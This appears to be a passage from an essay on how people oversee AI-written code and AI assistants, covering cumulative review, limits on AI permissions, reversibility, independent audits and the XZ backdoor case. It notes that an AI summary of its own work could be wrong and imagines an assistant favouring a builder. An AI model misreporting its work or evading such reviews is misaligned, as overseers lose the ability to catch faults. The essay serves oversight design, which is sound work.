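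The volume is usually much larger. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now release eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If review took as long per line as before, someone who used to spend five hours a week on it would now need forty. Companies therefore look for shortcuts. A team at Google Cloud approves some changes provided they pass their tests, which avoids waiting 12 hours for a colleague in another time zone. Reviewers also get an AI-written summary of what each change does, what it might break and how risky it is.

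These are sensible ways to handle a large amount of ordinary code. But a reviewer who relies on the AI's summary of its work could approve faulty code if the summary is wrong. The same team has moved its reviewers' attention from style to overall design, which is probably a better use of their time because someone who thinks about how the parts fit together is more likely to notice what they do as a whole.

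### Checking the sum

Reviewing cumulative effects means comparing the whole system with what it was like some time ago, instead of comparing each new version with the last. Suppose that every approved change makes a program 0.1% slower. Nobody would reject a change for that. After 260 changes, one a week for five years, the program takes

$$1.001^{260} \approx 1.30$$

times as long to run. A reviewer who tests each version against last week's would approve all 260, but anyone who tests it against the five-year-old version will notice the difference at once.

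Comparing over time works best when people know what to measure. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that the results are hard to judge without an outside standard. The comparison can also miss pieces A and B, which change nothing until C arrives. To catch them, the reviewer needs something like Isak and Dressman's inventory of collected components.

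Limits on what an AI may do don't depend on anyone recognising the plan. An assistant who never handles building permits can't use them to favour a builder. In the XZ case, a Linux developer proposed in February 2024 to remove a connection between XZ and another component, as part of a wider effort to cut such connections. According to Cox, the change would apparently have defeated the attack, and the component's maintainers accepted it three weeks before Freund's warning, but it came too late to protect the versions already in circulation.

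But limits also rule out useful work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around limits and countries without them to get ahead, so they regard limits mostly as stopgaps. This is a serious objection to limiting AI across a whole economy, though a much weaker one to a company's rule that the AI that writes its code can't also release it.

Reversibility gives people time to find what they missed. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, went back to an older release of XZ on the day Freund warned it. But going back would not have undone any break-ins, and Debian also stopped to rebuild the machines that prepare its software, apparently in case the backdoor had reached them. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the problem while it can still be undone, so reversibility and cumulative review depend on each other.

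An independent auditor is better placed to do that review than the people who approved the individual outputs, who have already decided that each piece was fine and may have to admit a mistake. The auditor has no such stake and may look at different evidence, as Freund did by accident. But audits are slow and usually cover only a sample. If the auditors depend on the same AI, as METR partly did in the Hugging Face investigation, they may also miss what it misses. With eight times as much code to examine, auditors can hardly avoid using AI, but they can read some of the original material themselves.

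Audits and cumulative reviews, like alarms that come late, suit harm that people can still repair. The mayor might therefore keep the assistant out of any sale of town land, continue signing the ordinary letters, and once a year ask someone from outside the office to read all the letters, sorted by recipient.
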